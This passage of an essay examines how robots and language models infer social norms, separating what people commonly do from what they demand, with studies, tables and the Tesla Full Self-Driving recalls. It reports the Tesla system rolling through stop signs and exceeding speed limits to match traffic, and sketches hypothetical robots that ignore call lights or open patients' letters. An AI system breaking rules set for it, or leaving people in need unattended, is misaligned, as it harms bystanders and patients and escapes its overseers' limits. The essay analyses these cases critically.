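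*Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that learned from demonstrations how to move among others. It learned to avoid deadlocks, in which it and others block each other's way, without being programmed to. The researchers acknowledge that it depends heavily on good demonstrations and that "good" is hard to measure. Somebody therefore has to decide which demonstrations show good behaviour before the robot learns from them, which is a judgement about what people ought to do.

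### Learning by being stopped

A robot can learn things from a correction that it cannot learn by watching. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) gives the example of a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" The robot learns that the mug is Casey's, that it must not pick the mug up, and that the first fact is the reason for the second. If it had only watched, it would have seen that nobody touched the mug, but that could also have been because nobody needed it. The researchers gave a real robot this ability. After one of them stopped it from throwing away an object that belonged to him, it refused when another asked it to throw the object away.

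The drawback is that the robot has to start doing something wrong before anyone corrects it. Malle and colleagues do not want robots to learn how to treat people by trial and error. *NormGym* suggests that current language models depend on this kind of learning. Li and colleagues placed each model in a simulated community, such as a café, with a hidden and deliberately arbitrary rule about, for example, which door to leave by or what shape a queue should take. For 200 steps the model could watch the other agents, and a red X appeared on anyone who broke the rule. In later tests, the best model completed its tasks without breaking the rule 55.3% of the time. The models sometimes changed their behaviour after their own violations, but they learned little from watching others comply or receive a red X. Real communities are harder in one respect, because people do not object to every violation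 immediately and publicly.

### When doing as others do is enough

A robot doesn't always need to know what people approve of. When two people meet in a corridor, it doesn't matter whether they keep right or left, as long as they both do the same. Game theorists call this a coordination game. *The Rules We Live By* describes conventions as solutions to such games, in which people may prefer one solution but mostly want to match what others do.

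If 80% of people in a corridor keep right, a robot that keeps right will get in the way of 20% of the people it meets, while one that keeps left will get in the way of 80%. The robot should therefore keep to whichever side most people use. Asking people which side everyone ought to use could make things worse. If most said left but went on keeping right, a robot that followed their answers would repeatedly bump into them.

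This reasoning applies only if people are content to follow the common practice once others do. Waiting for ice cream is different, because a selfish customer would be happiest if everyone else waited and she didn't. The reasoning also assumes that the practice harms nobody outside the game. If people who keep right have to squeeze past a patient's bed, the fact that most people keep right isn't enough to show that the robot should.

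### When conduct and approval conflict

Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the Right Thing*, studied what people do when others behave in one way and approve of another. They used the dictator game, in which one player divides $10 and the other has no say. Before choosing, dividers read what 60% of the dividers in an earlier session had done, or what 60% had said dividers should do. The researchers counted giving $4 or $5 as fair and $1 or $2 as selfish.

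| Message about earlier dividers | Dividers expected to be fair | Dividers expected to think they should be fair | Dividers who were fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most were fair | 64% | 68% | 52% |
| Most said dividers should be fair | 60% | 67% | 48% |
| Most were selfish | 37% | 41% | 33% |
| Most said dividers should be selfish | 18% | 25% | 21% |

The first two columns of percentages show what dividers expected of one another. Messages about behaviour changed what dividers thought others approved of, and messages about approval changed what they thought others would do. Deutchman and colleagues later measured the same mixing of what is common with what is right.

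Two further groups read conflicting messages. Bicchieri and Xiao report that dividers' choices depended on what they expected others to do, and that what they expected others to approve of made no significant difference once the analysis controlled for those expectations. People often cite this result as evidence that what others do influences behaviour more than what others approve of when the two conflict.

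The dividers' choices give this conclusion less support. If dividers mainly followed what others did, more of them should have been fair when told that others were fair but approved of selfishness than when told that others were selfish but approved of fairness. Raihani and McAuliffe (2014) report in *Dictator Game Giving* that the two groups did not differ. The conclusion therefore rests on the expectations that dividers reported after dividing the money. Some who had kept most of it may have found it comforting to believe that others would do the same.

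Raihani and McAuliffe's own experiment pointed the other way. Nearly 1,200 online dividers had $1 each. Some read that most people give at least 20 or 50 cents, and others read that "it is suggested" they give at least that much. Control groups read about the ages of people on the website. The suggestion made dividers more likely to give the stated amount, but information about what most people give had no clear effect. However, the suggestion seemed to come from the researchers, so it was closer to an instruction than to information about what other dividers approved of. Neither experiment settles which kind of norm has more influence, and the answer probably depends on who approves.

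Even a clear result would only help a robot predict what people will do. A divider who keeps $9 after hearing that most others were selfish may still think an equal split is right.

### A rule that few people keep

Suppose a newcomer to the office learns that everyone is supposed to wash their mug but hardly anyone does. Malle and colleagues would not call this a norm, though Bicchieri might. Neither definition settles whether the newcomer ought to wash their mug anyway.

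One excuse for ignoring a rule that others ignore is that following it alone would be pointless. This is a good excuse when the rule is to keep left and everyone keeps right, since following it would only cause collisions. It is a poor excuse for leaving a dirty mug in a shared kitchen, because each washed mug means one fewer in the sink, whatever anyone else does. Another excuse is that it is unfair to make an effort that others avoid. This excuse carries some weight for a person, who gives up time that colleagues keep.

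It has less force for a robot, which has no free time to lose. Oldenburg and Tan note that designers can often give machines a built-in motive to comply, so a robot need not become less compliant when others break a rule. But the owner may still lose out. If one family's robot always waits its turn at a shop while other robots push in, the family waits longer for its groceries and can fairly complain. Making robots too ready to comply is also risky. In one of Oldenburg and Tan's experiments, three learners started without any norms, treated each other's tentative behaviour as evidence of norms, and settled on a shared set of rules, many of which served no purpose.

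A robot that only watches would probably never discover the washing-up rule. Suppose it sees two people wash their mugs and eight leave them, and it uses the same numbers as at the ice cream stand, with 2 points of effort for washing up and a penalty of 4 points for breaking a norm. These ten observations favour "no norm" by about 160,000 to 1. If the robot instead assumes a weak norm, with a penalty of 1 point, they favour the norm by only 1.15 to 1, so the behaviour fits a weak norm about as well as no norm. To find out which it is, the robot would have to ask someone or wait for a complaint.

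## Language models as a source of norms

The robot's designer could ask a large language model (a program trained to predict text) whether a washing-up rule exists, instead of asking the people in the office. One survey described below took ten months to collect ratings of everyday behaviour in 90 societies, and a model can estimate all those ratings far more quickly. But the model's answer is not based on observing the office kitchen. Whether the answer reflects a descriptive or an injunctive norm depends on the text the model learned from, its later training and the wording of the question.

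### What goes into the answer

Text about office kitchens includes descriptions of what people do and notices about what they should do. It also contains many complaints, which people write only when something has annoyed them. They have no reason to write about an office where everyone washes up. Text is therefore a poor record of how common an act is, but probably a better record of what people object to.

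Collections of norms drawn from text have the same slant. In *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), crowd workers wrote rules of thumb about everyday situations. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) lists four sources for these situations: a Reddit forum for confessions, another where users ask whether they were in the wrong, the advice column *Dear Abby*, and a set of short stories about everyday life. The first three consist largely of situations that somebody felt guilty or unsure about.

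Social Chemistry 101 labeled norms more carefully than most robot norm surveys. Workers judged how good or bad an action was, estimated how many people would agree with the rule, and separately rated the social pressure to comply. These labels correspond roughly to a personal normative belief, a guess at the agreement rate, and demand, but none is a compliance rate. Washing one's mug might score high on the first two and low on the third. Delphi, a model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021 and trained partly on this collection, gave a single short verdict on an act, such as "it's rude", so a user could not tell whether nearly everyone agreed or whether anyone would insist on compliance.

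Today's chatbots go through further training, in which developers reward the answers that they or their raters consider good. This moves a model away from what people write and towards what the developers think it should say. The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique meant to make AI responses less boring* describes an analysis of 6,874 pairs of answers, in which raters almost always preferred the answer that an untuned model ranked as more likely. This preference resembles the tendency, described earlier, to treat what is common as right, although familiar wording is not the same as common conduct.

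### Between the average and the ideal

People asked what amount of television is "normal" tend to name a figure between the average and the ideal. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, found a similar pattern in language models. They invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 a list of 100 people's glubbing hours, averaging about 45, with a grade from A+ to D− beside each number. They asked the model either to give the average or to "pick a sample number". The table shows the means over 100 runs.

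| Hours with the best grades | Average reported by GPT-4 | Sample picked by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Low | 45.0 | 36.5 |
| Close to 45 | 45.0 | 45.0 |

GPT-4 could work out the average, so the shift was not an arithmetic error. It also disappeared when the researchers removed the grades or assigned them at random. The shift was much larger downwards (8.5 hours) than upwards (1.8 hours), which the ideal alone does not explain.

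The researchers then turned to 500 real quantities in ten domains. In separate conversations, they asked for the average number of hours of television a person watches in a day, the ideal number, and simply "the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day". They measured the shift as

α = (*A* − *S*) × sign(*A* − *I*)

where *A* is the model's average, *I* its ideal and *S* its answer to the third question. If the average is 4 hours, the ideal 2 and the answer 3, then α is 1, and its positive sign means that the answer has moved towards the ideal. GPT-4's answers moved that way for 304 of the 444 quantities that could be tested, or 68%, where chance would give 50%.

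This second result has another possible explanation. A few people who watch television all day raise the average above what most people watch, so a model that described a typical viewer would give a figure below the average, which is also where the ideal lies. This explanation does not apply to the glubbing result, because the glubbing hours were spread evenly around their average. That result is therefore better evidence that ideals affect the answers.

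Almost every model tested showed the shift. It was present before the models were trained to follow instructions and stronger afterwards. The share of answers on the ideal side rose from 61% to 72% for the smaller Llama 3 model and from 73% to 78% for the larger one. Much of the ideal therefore seems to come from the text the models learned from before instruction training. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently, although the shift tended to grow with model size.

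Blending the average with the ideal could do harm when a designer needs a factual estimate. Sivaprasad and colleagues had a model play a doctor and estimate how many weeks patients with various symptoms would need to recover. In 26 of 35 cases, the estimate differed from the model's own average in the direction of its ideal, which was usually shorter. A care robot that used a model to estimate how long residents take to eat lunch might likewise start clearing the plates too early.

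The researchers also conclude that the models' ideals differ from people's, because how far the models' answers shifted from the average towards the ideal was uncorrelated, across quantities, with how far people's answers did (−0.02). But people and models could share an ideal, such as two hours of television, and still shift towards it by different amounts.

### Asking for one kind of norm at a time

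Models give quite different answers when a question makes clear which kind of norm it is about. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models cases in which someone witnesses a crime. The crimes ranged from a shove in a hallway to a beating that puts the victim in hospital, and the perpetrator could be anyone from a stranger to a family member. The study used three questions: "Is it right to report it?", "Do people report it?" and "Do you report it?"

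In every model, the median rate of yes answers to the first question, whether reporting is right, was above 90%. The rate for the second, whether people report, was much lower, and it fell as the relationship between offender and witness became closer. When a best friend was burgling a house, for example, o3-mini answered that reporting the friend was right but that loyalty keeps people from doing it. Answers to "Do you report it?" were closer to the answers about what is right than to those about what people do. A robot that asked a model what to do would therefore probably get an answer about what is right, even if the same model would predict that hardly anyone acts that way.

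The first question asks for the model's own verdict, which is closer to a personal normative belief than to an injunctive norm, though the researchers treat it as the latter. No question covered what most people approve of. The check against human answers is weaker still, because the researchers validated the models' predictions of what people do by having four annotators decide whether each of 80 cases *should* be reported. The experiment shows that models distinguish the two questions, but not that their predictions about behaviour are correct.

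### How well models predict approval

Most comparisons of language models with people concern approval. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* asked models to estimate the average approval rating that Americans would give each of 555 combinations of behaviour and situation. GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the averages of people's own ratings, and they were closer to those averages than the ratings of any of the 555 participants.

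This comparison favoured the models, because a participant who sincerely disagreed with the majority counted as inaccurate. The researchers reply that a rating of appropriateness is largely a person's estimate of a shared standard. A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), avoided the problem by asking 320 people to estimate the average rating too, so that people and models were both predicting approval. Six models were still clearly more accurate than the average person.

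The models' mistakes in the first study show the influence of text. The table lists some of the largest, with appropriateness rated from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

| Behaviour | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing at the movies | 4.6 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
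| Reading in church | 6.4 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Reading in class | 7.9 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

The researchers suggest that books and films often show romance in cinemas but rarely show how it annoys people sitting nearby. The word "mumbling" sounds negative, but mumbling is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. People probably associate reading in church with hymns and scripture, while some models seem to have treated it as reading a personal book.

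Different models also tend to err in the same direction. The follow-up found that averaging several models' estimates helped little, whereas averaging people's estimates helped a lot because individuals made different mistakes. Combining people and models worked best. Agreement among three models that reading in church is rude therefore gives a designer less evidence than three independent opinions would.

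A designer cannot recreate a survey by asking one model the same question a hundred times and counting the yeses. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) explains that models trained to follow instructions can describe how answers are spread across a population, but their own repeated answers do not reproduce that spread. In an office split 60 to 40 over mugs, a model might give the majority's answer nearly every time, and the count would look like near-unanimous agreement. Asking the model to estimate the split is more promising, although the estimate may still be wrong.

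### Whose approval?

The good results above are for the United States. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested four newer models on 90 societies. In these societies, 25,422 people, most of them students, rated how appropriate 15 behaviours were in 10 situations, and the models predicted each society's average rating. The human ratings again measured approval.

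All four models underestimated the differences between societies, predicting differences that were on average 43% to 49% of the measured size. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. Using the local language helped only modestly. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire and gave different ratings, but no model reproduced the difference in either English or Arabic.

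The models were fairly accurate on kissing and flirting but did badly on talking and reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in conduct they find vulgar. If so, models are least reliable on the ordinary behaviour that matters most to a household robot, such as when it may start talking. The models also rated behaviour as less acceptable on average than people did, by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a scale five points wide. This may be because people write more about what annoys them than about what they tolerate, but the researchers did not test that.

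When the researchers named no society, the models' answers were closest, or in one case second closest, to those they gave for the United States. Yet these answers did not match actual American ratings especially well. The United States ranked between 4th and 24th among the 90 surveyed societies in how closely its ratings matched each model's answers. A designer who does not name a country will therefore tend to get the norms that the model attributes to the United States.

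Average ratings do not show what to do when two norms conflict, which is common when a robot shares a space with people. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests how models handle such conflicts in visual scenes. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, so a norm of keeping a safe distance conflicts with a norm of helping. The model has to choose the most appropriate action and the best justification for it, and identify every sensible action. This too is a test of approval, because the correct answer is the action that fits the situation best, whatever hikers usually do. The model can choose it without knowing how strongly people would demand it.

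None of these comparisons checked a model's estimates against observed behaviour. They give a designer some reason to trust a model on what Americans approve of, but not on how many people leave mugs in the sink.

### Labelling facts and judging violations

Some designers may prefer to have a model report only facts, such as whether someone is holding a phone, and let the robot apply the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, in *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), found a problem with this approach. They asked some people whether an image showed a factual feature, such as a dog that looked aggressive. They asked others, who knew of a rule against such dogs, whether the dog broke the rule. If the rule forbids exactly that feature, the two groups should give equivalent answers, but they did not.

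People who labelled only the facts were significantly more likely to mark something that would count as a violation than people who judged whether the rule was broken. According to MIT IMES's *Study: AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations*, the gap ranged from 8% for images judged against a dress code to 20% for images of dogs. Community Jameel's *Algorithms are making important decisions. What could possibly go wrong?* reports that models trained on the factual labels also found more violations than models trained on people's judgments of the rule. Balagopalan suggests that people are more lenient when they know they are judging someone, though the experiment did not test why.

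The researchers call the factual labels "descriptive", but these labels are unrelated to descriptive norms. Labelling a dog as aggressive does not mean that aggressive dogs are common. The finding concerns the gap between what a rule literally forbids and what people treat as breaking it, not the gap between descriptive and injunctive norms. A robot that combined a phone detector with a rule against phones would object to a library visitor who whispers "hold on" and takes the call outside, though most people who knew the rule would probably not object.

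### Learning a group's rules on the spot

Rather than rely on its training, a language model could also watch a particular group and infer the group's rules, as the models in *NormGym* tried to do. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding a newcomer model to a group of models discussing difficult exam questions. The group followed a hidden and pointless rule, such as replacing "because" with "brimble". Members shared their reasoning with the newcomer only if its messages followed the rule, and otherwise replied "No response."

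Newcomers that could only consult earlier discussions mostly failed to learn the rule, even when they ran on a leading model. They did better with a component that inferred a rule and edited their messages to follow it, but results varied widely between rules.

The researchers then added habits that the group did not enforce. The group's messages had to contain a certain symbol, but they also contained a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". One newcomer concluded that every response "must" include all four. The better a newcomer followed the real rule, the more of the useless habits it tended to copy. Copying everything is a sensible precaution when it carries no penalty, but newcomers kept doing it when the researchers penalised unnecessary copying. Components designed to track the group's refusals copied less but did not stop. Wynn and colleagues note that children also imitate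 pointless actions, but do so less when imitation has drawbacks or when the action has another explanation.

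## What goes wrong when common behaviour is treated as obligation

The newcomer models that copied a group's useless habits treated common behaviour as a rule. Robots can also make other mistakes, depending on whether people commonly do something and whether they demand it of each other. The table sorts these mistakes using hospital examples. It counts leaving something alone as a behaviour.

| | Staff demand it | Staff do not demand it |
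|---|---|---|
| Common | Leaving patients' letters unopened. There is nothing to see, so the robot never learns the prohibition. | Taking milk in coffee. The robot mistakes a habit for a duty. |
| Rare | Answering call lights promptly. The robot misses the duty, and may learn that ignoring the lights is permitted or even required. | Humming on the ward. The robot mistakes a harmless oddity for a violation. |

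A call light comes on when a patient presses a button for help. A robot that looks for prompt answers to call lights will see few and store no duty to answer promptly. If it looks instead at what staff do when a light comes on, it will see that most carry on with their work, and may store this as permitted. If it treats majority behaviour as binding, it will infer that it must carry on too, and will leave the patient waiting even when it has nothing else to do.

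People may also rarely perform a duty because they rarely have occasion to. Nearly all staff would move patients out of a burning ward, but a robot could work there for years without seeing them do it. If it only counted acts, it would rank adding milk far above evacuating patients. Dividing the number of acts by the number of occasions would correct this once the robot had seen a fire. It would not help with the duty to answer call lights, because those come on all day and staff mostly let them wait.

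If a robot learns that most people in an office take milk in their coffee and treats this habit as a duty, the harm depends on how it uses the norm. If it applies the norm only to its own conduct, it may waste some milk. If it also serves coffee, it will give milk to a colleague who can't digest it. If it also corrects people, it will scold that colleague for asking for black coffee, interfering with a choice that nobody else had questioned.

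The robot's failure to learn the prohibition causes trouble when it gets a task the staff have never had to think about. Suppose a doctor asks it to find out when a patient's next appointment is. The quickest plan may be to open the letters on the bedside table, and the robot's norm base contains no rule against that.

People also notice some of these mistakes sooner than others. A robot that reports a nurse for humming is annoying, so somebody will probably have it fixed within the week. But if a robot lets call lights wait as the staff do, they may never see anything wrong with it.

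### Call lights and coffee

Suppose that the staff of a ward answer 30% of call lights promptly, although 95% of them say that one should, and that 90% take milk in their coffee, which nobody demands. A robot that treats common behaviour as obligation could get its priorities backwards and rank taking milk in coffee above answering call lights promptly.

The 95% is an agreement rate and does not measure how strongly people feel. Suppose the designer also asked staff how strongly they require each act of one another, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (absolutely), and the answers averaged 0.9 for call lights and 0 for milk.

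| | Compliance rate | Agreement rate | Strength of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer call lights promptly | 30% | 95% | 0.9 |
| Take milk in coffee | 90% | 0% | 0 |

Suppose a robot is making coffee for the staff when a call light comes on, and it has time either to add the milk or to answer the light. Like the planner described earlier, it adds up the penalties for the norms each plan breaks and picks the plan with the lowest total. If the designer has used compliance rates as penalties, the penalty is 0.9 for leaving out the milk and 0.3 for ignoring the patient, so the robot adds the milk. If the designer has used the demand values instead, there is no penalty for leaving out the milk and a penalty of 0.9 for ignoring the patient, so the robot goes to the patient.

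The compliance rates are still useful for predicting what people will do. A robot can use them to order enough milk for 90 cups in every 100, and to expect a nurse to answer promptly only three times in ten. If it knew only how strongly staff demand prompt answers, it might assume that somebody was already on the way and stay where it was.

Combining the two values into one score, as the linear approximation of demand would do, gives up this advantage. If compliance has weight *w* and demand has weight 1 − *w*, the scores are:

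- call lights: 0.3*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*) = 0.9 − 0.6*w*
- milk: 0.9*w*

Milk scores higher than call lights whenever *w* is above 0.6. With equal weights, call lights correctly score higher, at 0.60 to milk's 0.45, but milk now counts as a moderate duty. If the staff also usually have a biscuit with their coffee, and this habit gets the same score as milk, the penalty for leaving out both is 0.90, which exceeds the 0.60 for ignoring a call light. The robot will then finish serving the coffee while the patient waits.

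A low compliance rate may also have a cause that does not apply to the robot. If the ward has too few nurses, they may leave call lights unanswered because they are busy with other patients. A robot that copied them would also ignore the lights, even though it could have helped to relieve the shortage.

### Rolling through stop signs

Tesla has let its cars commit a common traffic violation. In October 2020 it added a "rolling stop" function to the test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, the function let the car drive through a junction where every road has a stop sign at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. It worked only if the driver had enabled it, visibility was good, every road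 had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

After meeting NHTSA twice in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the function through another software update. Tesla knew of no collisions that the function had caused, but acknowledged that entering such a junction without stopping may increase the risk of one. NHTSA (2022) also named failing to stop as the hazard in its letter acknowledging the recall.

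Neither document mentions Tesla copying human drivers, and engineers appear to have written the list of conditions by hand. The connection with human habits is clearer in a 2023 demonstration of a later version, described by InsideEVs. The car slowed at a stop sign and drove over the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs, according to the company's data. Elon Musk said that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

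If the figure of 0.5% is roughly right, a system that learned only from how often drivers stop would almost never stop. The figure probably counts only complete halts, since many drivers slow to walking pace and look around. It also doesn't show what drivers approve of. A stop sign expresses an official rule, like the sign against phones in Ana's library, and other motorists may not mind a slow roll through an empty junction. A well-designed survey of drivers might therefore have found little demand for the full stop that the law and the regulator required.

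A second recall, in 2023, covered 362,758 cars. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), the system could in rare circumstances "infringe upon local traffic laws or customs". One listed concern was how long the car stood at certain stop signs when nobody else was near. The phrase implies that laws and customs agree, but at a stop sign that almost nobody fully obeys, a car can follow only one of them. Tesla carried out the recall without agreeing with the regulator's analysis.

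NHTSA has since opened a wider investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which covers about 2.88 million cars. It mainly concerns cars that drove through red lights or into oncoming lanes. Copied habits probably don't explain these violations, because most drivers do neither.

In Europe the debate is about speeding. Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's case for approval there, says that a neural network learns patterns that "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Someone has to decide which driving counts as high quality, so the network does not simply copy what most drivers do. But Tesla also asked for permission to let the car exceed the detected speed limit when surrounding traffic is faster.

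The Dutch regulator approved the system in April 2026, and Claims Journal (2026) reports that Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium followed. An Estonian official said that speeding remained a concern but that the driver keeps ultimate responsibility. Drivers in Europe can set the car to exceed the speed limit by a chosen offset. The Finnish regulator, Traficom (2026), says this offset can be as much as 50%, but that the car cannot exceed 120 km/h on motorways. Traficom's Jukka Juhola said that because speeding is "very common in Finland", it may also become very common among drivers who use the system. In a letter quoted by Electrek, Sweden's road administration warned that letting automated systems systematically break speed limits could undermine the law, and asked the EU committee to reject the system unless Tesla removed the function.

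### The case for matching traffic

Tesla has a serious argument for the function. The company told Traficom that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic where other drivers exceed it. A much slower car makes other drivers brake or overtake, and both can cause crashes. Choosing a speed is therefore partly a coordination problem, like choosing which side of a corridor to walk on. The car may also have misread the limit, and the speed of other traffic is useful evidence of the correct one.

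To support the argument, Tesla analysed 708 randomly chosen moments in Europe when its car was driving above the limit it had detected and other cars were nearby. Tesla then excluded slow traffic, which left 680 moments. The car was no faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it in 98% of these, and it was never faster than the fastest of them. This is good evidence that the car follows the flow of traffic, but not that the flow was safe, because the analysis only compared the car's speed with that of the surrounding traffic.

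Better evidence comes from RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, in which the Dutch regulator defends its decision. It reports that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents". By Tesla's figures, people in Europe who manually drive its cars with active safety features have about 0.28 major collisions per million miles, or about four over that distance. The record is encouraging, but RDW does not define a relevant incident, drivers were supervising throughout, and the total does not separate speeding from the system's other behaviour.

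The argument also leaves out people who are not part of the traffic. A child crossing the road does not benefit from every car going at the same illegal speed. The argument does not support the rolling stop either, which the car performed only when it detected nobody nearby to coordinate with. Anyone defending the rolling stop would have to argue that the violation was harmless, which depends on how reliably the car could tell that the junction was empty.

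Finally, the argument takes the speed of other traffic as given. This is reasonable for a single car, but thousands of cars affect that speed. Keeping to the limit would force many drivers behind them to slow down too, so matching the traffic helps maintain the prevailing speed.

### When robots change what is common

The same thing could happen on the ward. Suppose a robot takes over half of the call lights and does what most staff do, so it answers none of them promptly. The ward's overall rate of prompt answers would fall from 30% to 15%, and a second robot that learned from the whole ward would find even stronger evidence that nobody has to hurry. If the first robot instead answered every light promptly, the overall rate would rise to 65%. The second robot might attribute the higher rate to the staff, even though their behaviour had not changed.

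Designers can avoid this error by leaving robots' acts out of the count. It is harder to prevent people from learning from what robots do, or from what robots tell them about other people. A robot might remind nurses that "seven in ten call lights go unanswered" to point out a problem, but the nurses would also learn that neglect is normal.

The household electricity study mentioned in the first section shows how such a message can misfire. *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (Schultz, Nolan and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment with 290 households in San Marcos, California. The researchers read electricity meters and left notes on people's doors stating how much electricity the household and the average neighbour had used. On half of the notes they also drew a face, happy if the household had used less than average and sad if it had used more.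 The table shows how daily use had changed about a week after the first note.

| Household's earlier use | Average only | Average and face |
|---|---|---|
| Above average | −1.22 kWh | −1.72 kWh |
| Below average | +0.89 kWh | +0.24 kWh (not significant) |

When the note gave only the average, heavy users cut back, but frugal households used about 9% more. Adding a happy face, a sign of approval, seemed to prevent this increase. The pattern was similar over the three weeks after a second note. Frugal households that had received no face were using 0.98 kWh a day more than before the first note, while use in those that had received a happy face had barely changed.

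Some of this movement would probably have happened without any notes, because a household that uses unusually little in one fortnight will often use more in the next. The experiment had no group without notes to compare against. Comparing frugal households with and without the face is a fairer test, since the researchers assigned the notes at random. Calculated from the published figures, the difference was 0.65 kWh after the first note, which could easily be chance, and 0.88 kWh in the longer term, which is just statistically significant. This is modest evidence that the face helped.

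Visitors to Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona were stealing so much fossilised wood that the park had put up signs warning of losses of 14 tons a year. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, suspected that such signs made stealing seem normal. To test different messages, they placed marked pieces of wood along three paths over five weekends, put one of four signs at the start of each path, and counted how many pieces disappeared. The experiment included 2,655 visitors.

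| Message on the sign | Pieces stolen |
|---|---|
| Many past visitors have removed wood | 19 of 240 (7.9%) |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 15 of 300 (5.0%) |
| Please leave the wood in the park | 16 of 300 (5.3%) |
| Please don't remove the wood | 5 of 300 (1.7%) |

The sign about past thefts did significantly worse than the other three combined, but the difference between the two signs about past visitors was not significant. Every path had a sign, so the experiment cannot show that the sign about past thefts caused more theft than having no sign. The tests also treated each piece of wood as independent, although one visitor could have taken several. The safest conclusion is that a plain request not to steal worked much better than a complaint about how many people do.

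Neither experiment involved a robot, so applying their results to robots is an inference. People may pay more or less attention to a robot than to a note from a university. In Endress and Ahmed's stories, ten different people wearing sunglasses were better evidence of what locals accept than one person seen ten times. It is unclear whether staff who see five identical robots ignore call lights would count them as five colleagues or as one machine that behaves the same way everywhere.

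What a robot says is easier to improve than the example it sets. If it has stored compliance and demand separately, it can tell the nurses that nearly all their colleagues think call lights deserve a prompt answer, without mentioning how few get one. This statement would be true, and closer to the happy face than to the sign about thefts. The omission could still mislead, for instance if a manager asked how the ward was doing, so the robot would need to give the compliance rate when asked.

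### When the demand itself is wrong

The remedy so far has been to measure what people demand separately from what they do. But a robot can get both values right and still act badly, because people can demand things that are wrong. The argument goes back to David Hume, who observed in the eighteenth century that writers move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how. A norm base that records what people demand still describes what is, so it does not by itself establish what a robot ought to do.

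1. A norm base records what a community does and what it demands.
2. Both are facts about the community.
3. No fact about what people do or demand is enough, by itself, to establish that anyone ought to do it.
4. The robot therefore needs a further premise, such as "One ought to do whatever one's community demands."
5. That premise is false, because communities sometimes demand unjust things.
6. So a robot can represent its community's norms perfectly and still do wrong by following them.

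The second premise is easy to overlook because reports of injunctive norms contain the word "ought". "Most nurses think one ought to answer call lights" only describes what nurses think, though it sounds like a moral statement. Someone who thinks call lights are a waste of time could agree that it is true.

History supports the fifth premise. Many white Americans both practised racial segregation and demanded it, and they punished people who broke its rules. A perfectly worded survey would have recorded a strong injunctive norm among them. On the ward, the staff might agree that patients who complain a lot should wait the longest. A robot that had measured this demand correctly would then make a frightened patient wait. Surveying the patients as well would probably reveal the problem with that rule. But a larger survey does not solve the general problem, because a majority can make demands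 that burden only a minority.

A defender of norm surveys can reply by weakening the fourth premise. The defender only has to claim that a robot has a good reason to do what people demand when the matter is one of convention and nobody suffers for it, not that a community is always right. For example, people rely on one another to wait in line and feel slighted when someone pushes in, so a robot has a reason to queue, even though another community could have settled on numbered tickets. Much of what robot norm surveys ask about is harmless convention like this. The defender can add that a designer who ignored what people demand would have to rely on personal judgement, which can also be wrong and which the people living with the robot never agreed to.

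This reply works for queues and greetings, but the robot has to recognise which norms are only conventions. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, proposes doing this with moral first principles, like the axioms described earlier. A norm is justified if the robot can link it to one of these principles or to another norm it has already justified. With a principle against letting people come to harm, the robot could justify answering call lights promptly if it knew that some patients who press the button have fallen. The rule about patients who complain would conflict with the same principle. Taking milk has no link to a moral principle, but it doesn't need one because it is a matter of taste.

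The robot would then keep what the population thinks should be done separate from what the robot itself should conclude. In the hospital, this would add a third value, alongside compliance and demand, for whether the demand has a justification.

Olson suggests testing for this with a task that psychologists have used to study how children tell morality from convention. The children hear about a transgression and say whether it would still be wrong if an authority allowed it, or if it happened somewhere else. A machine would learn first from ordinary examples and then from the same examples with the verdicts reversed. The reversal should change its judgments about conventions but not about moral matters. The Inverted World described earlier was a later, similar test.

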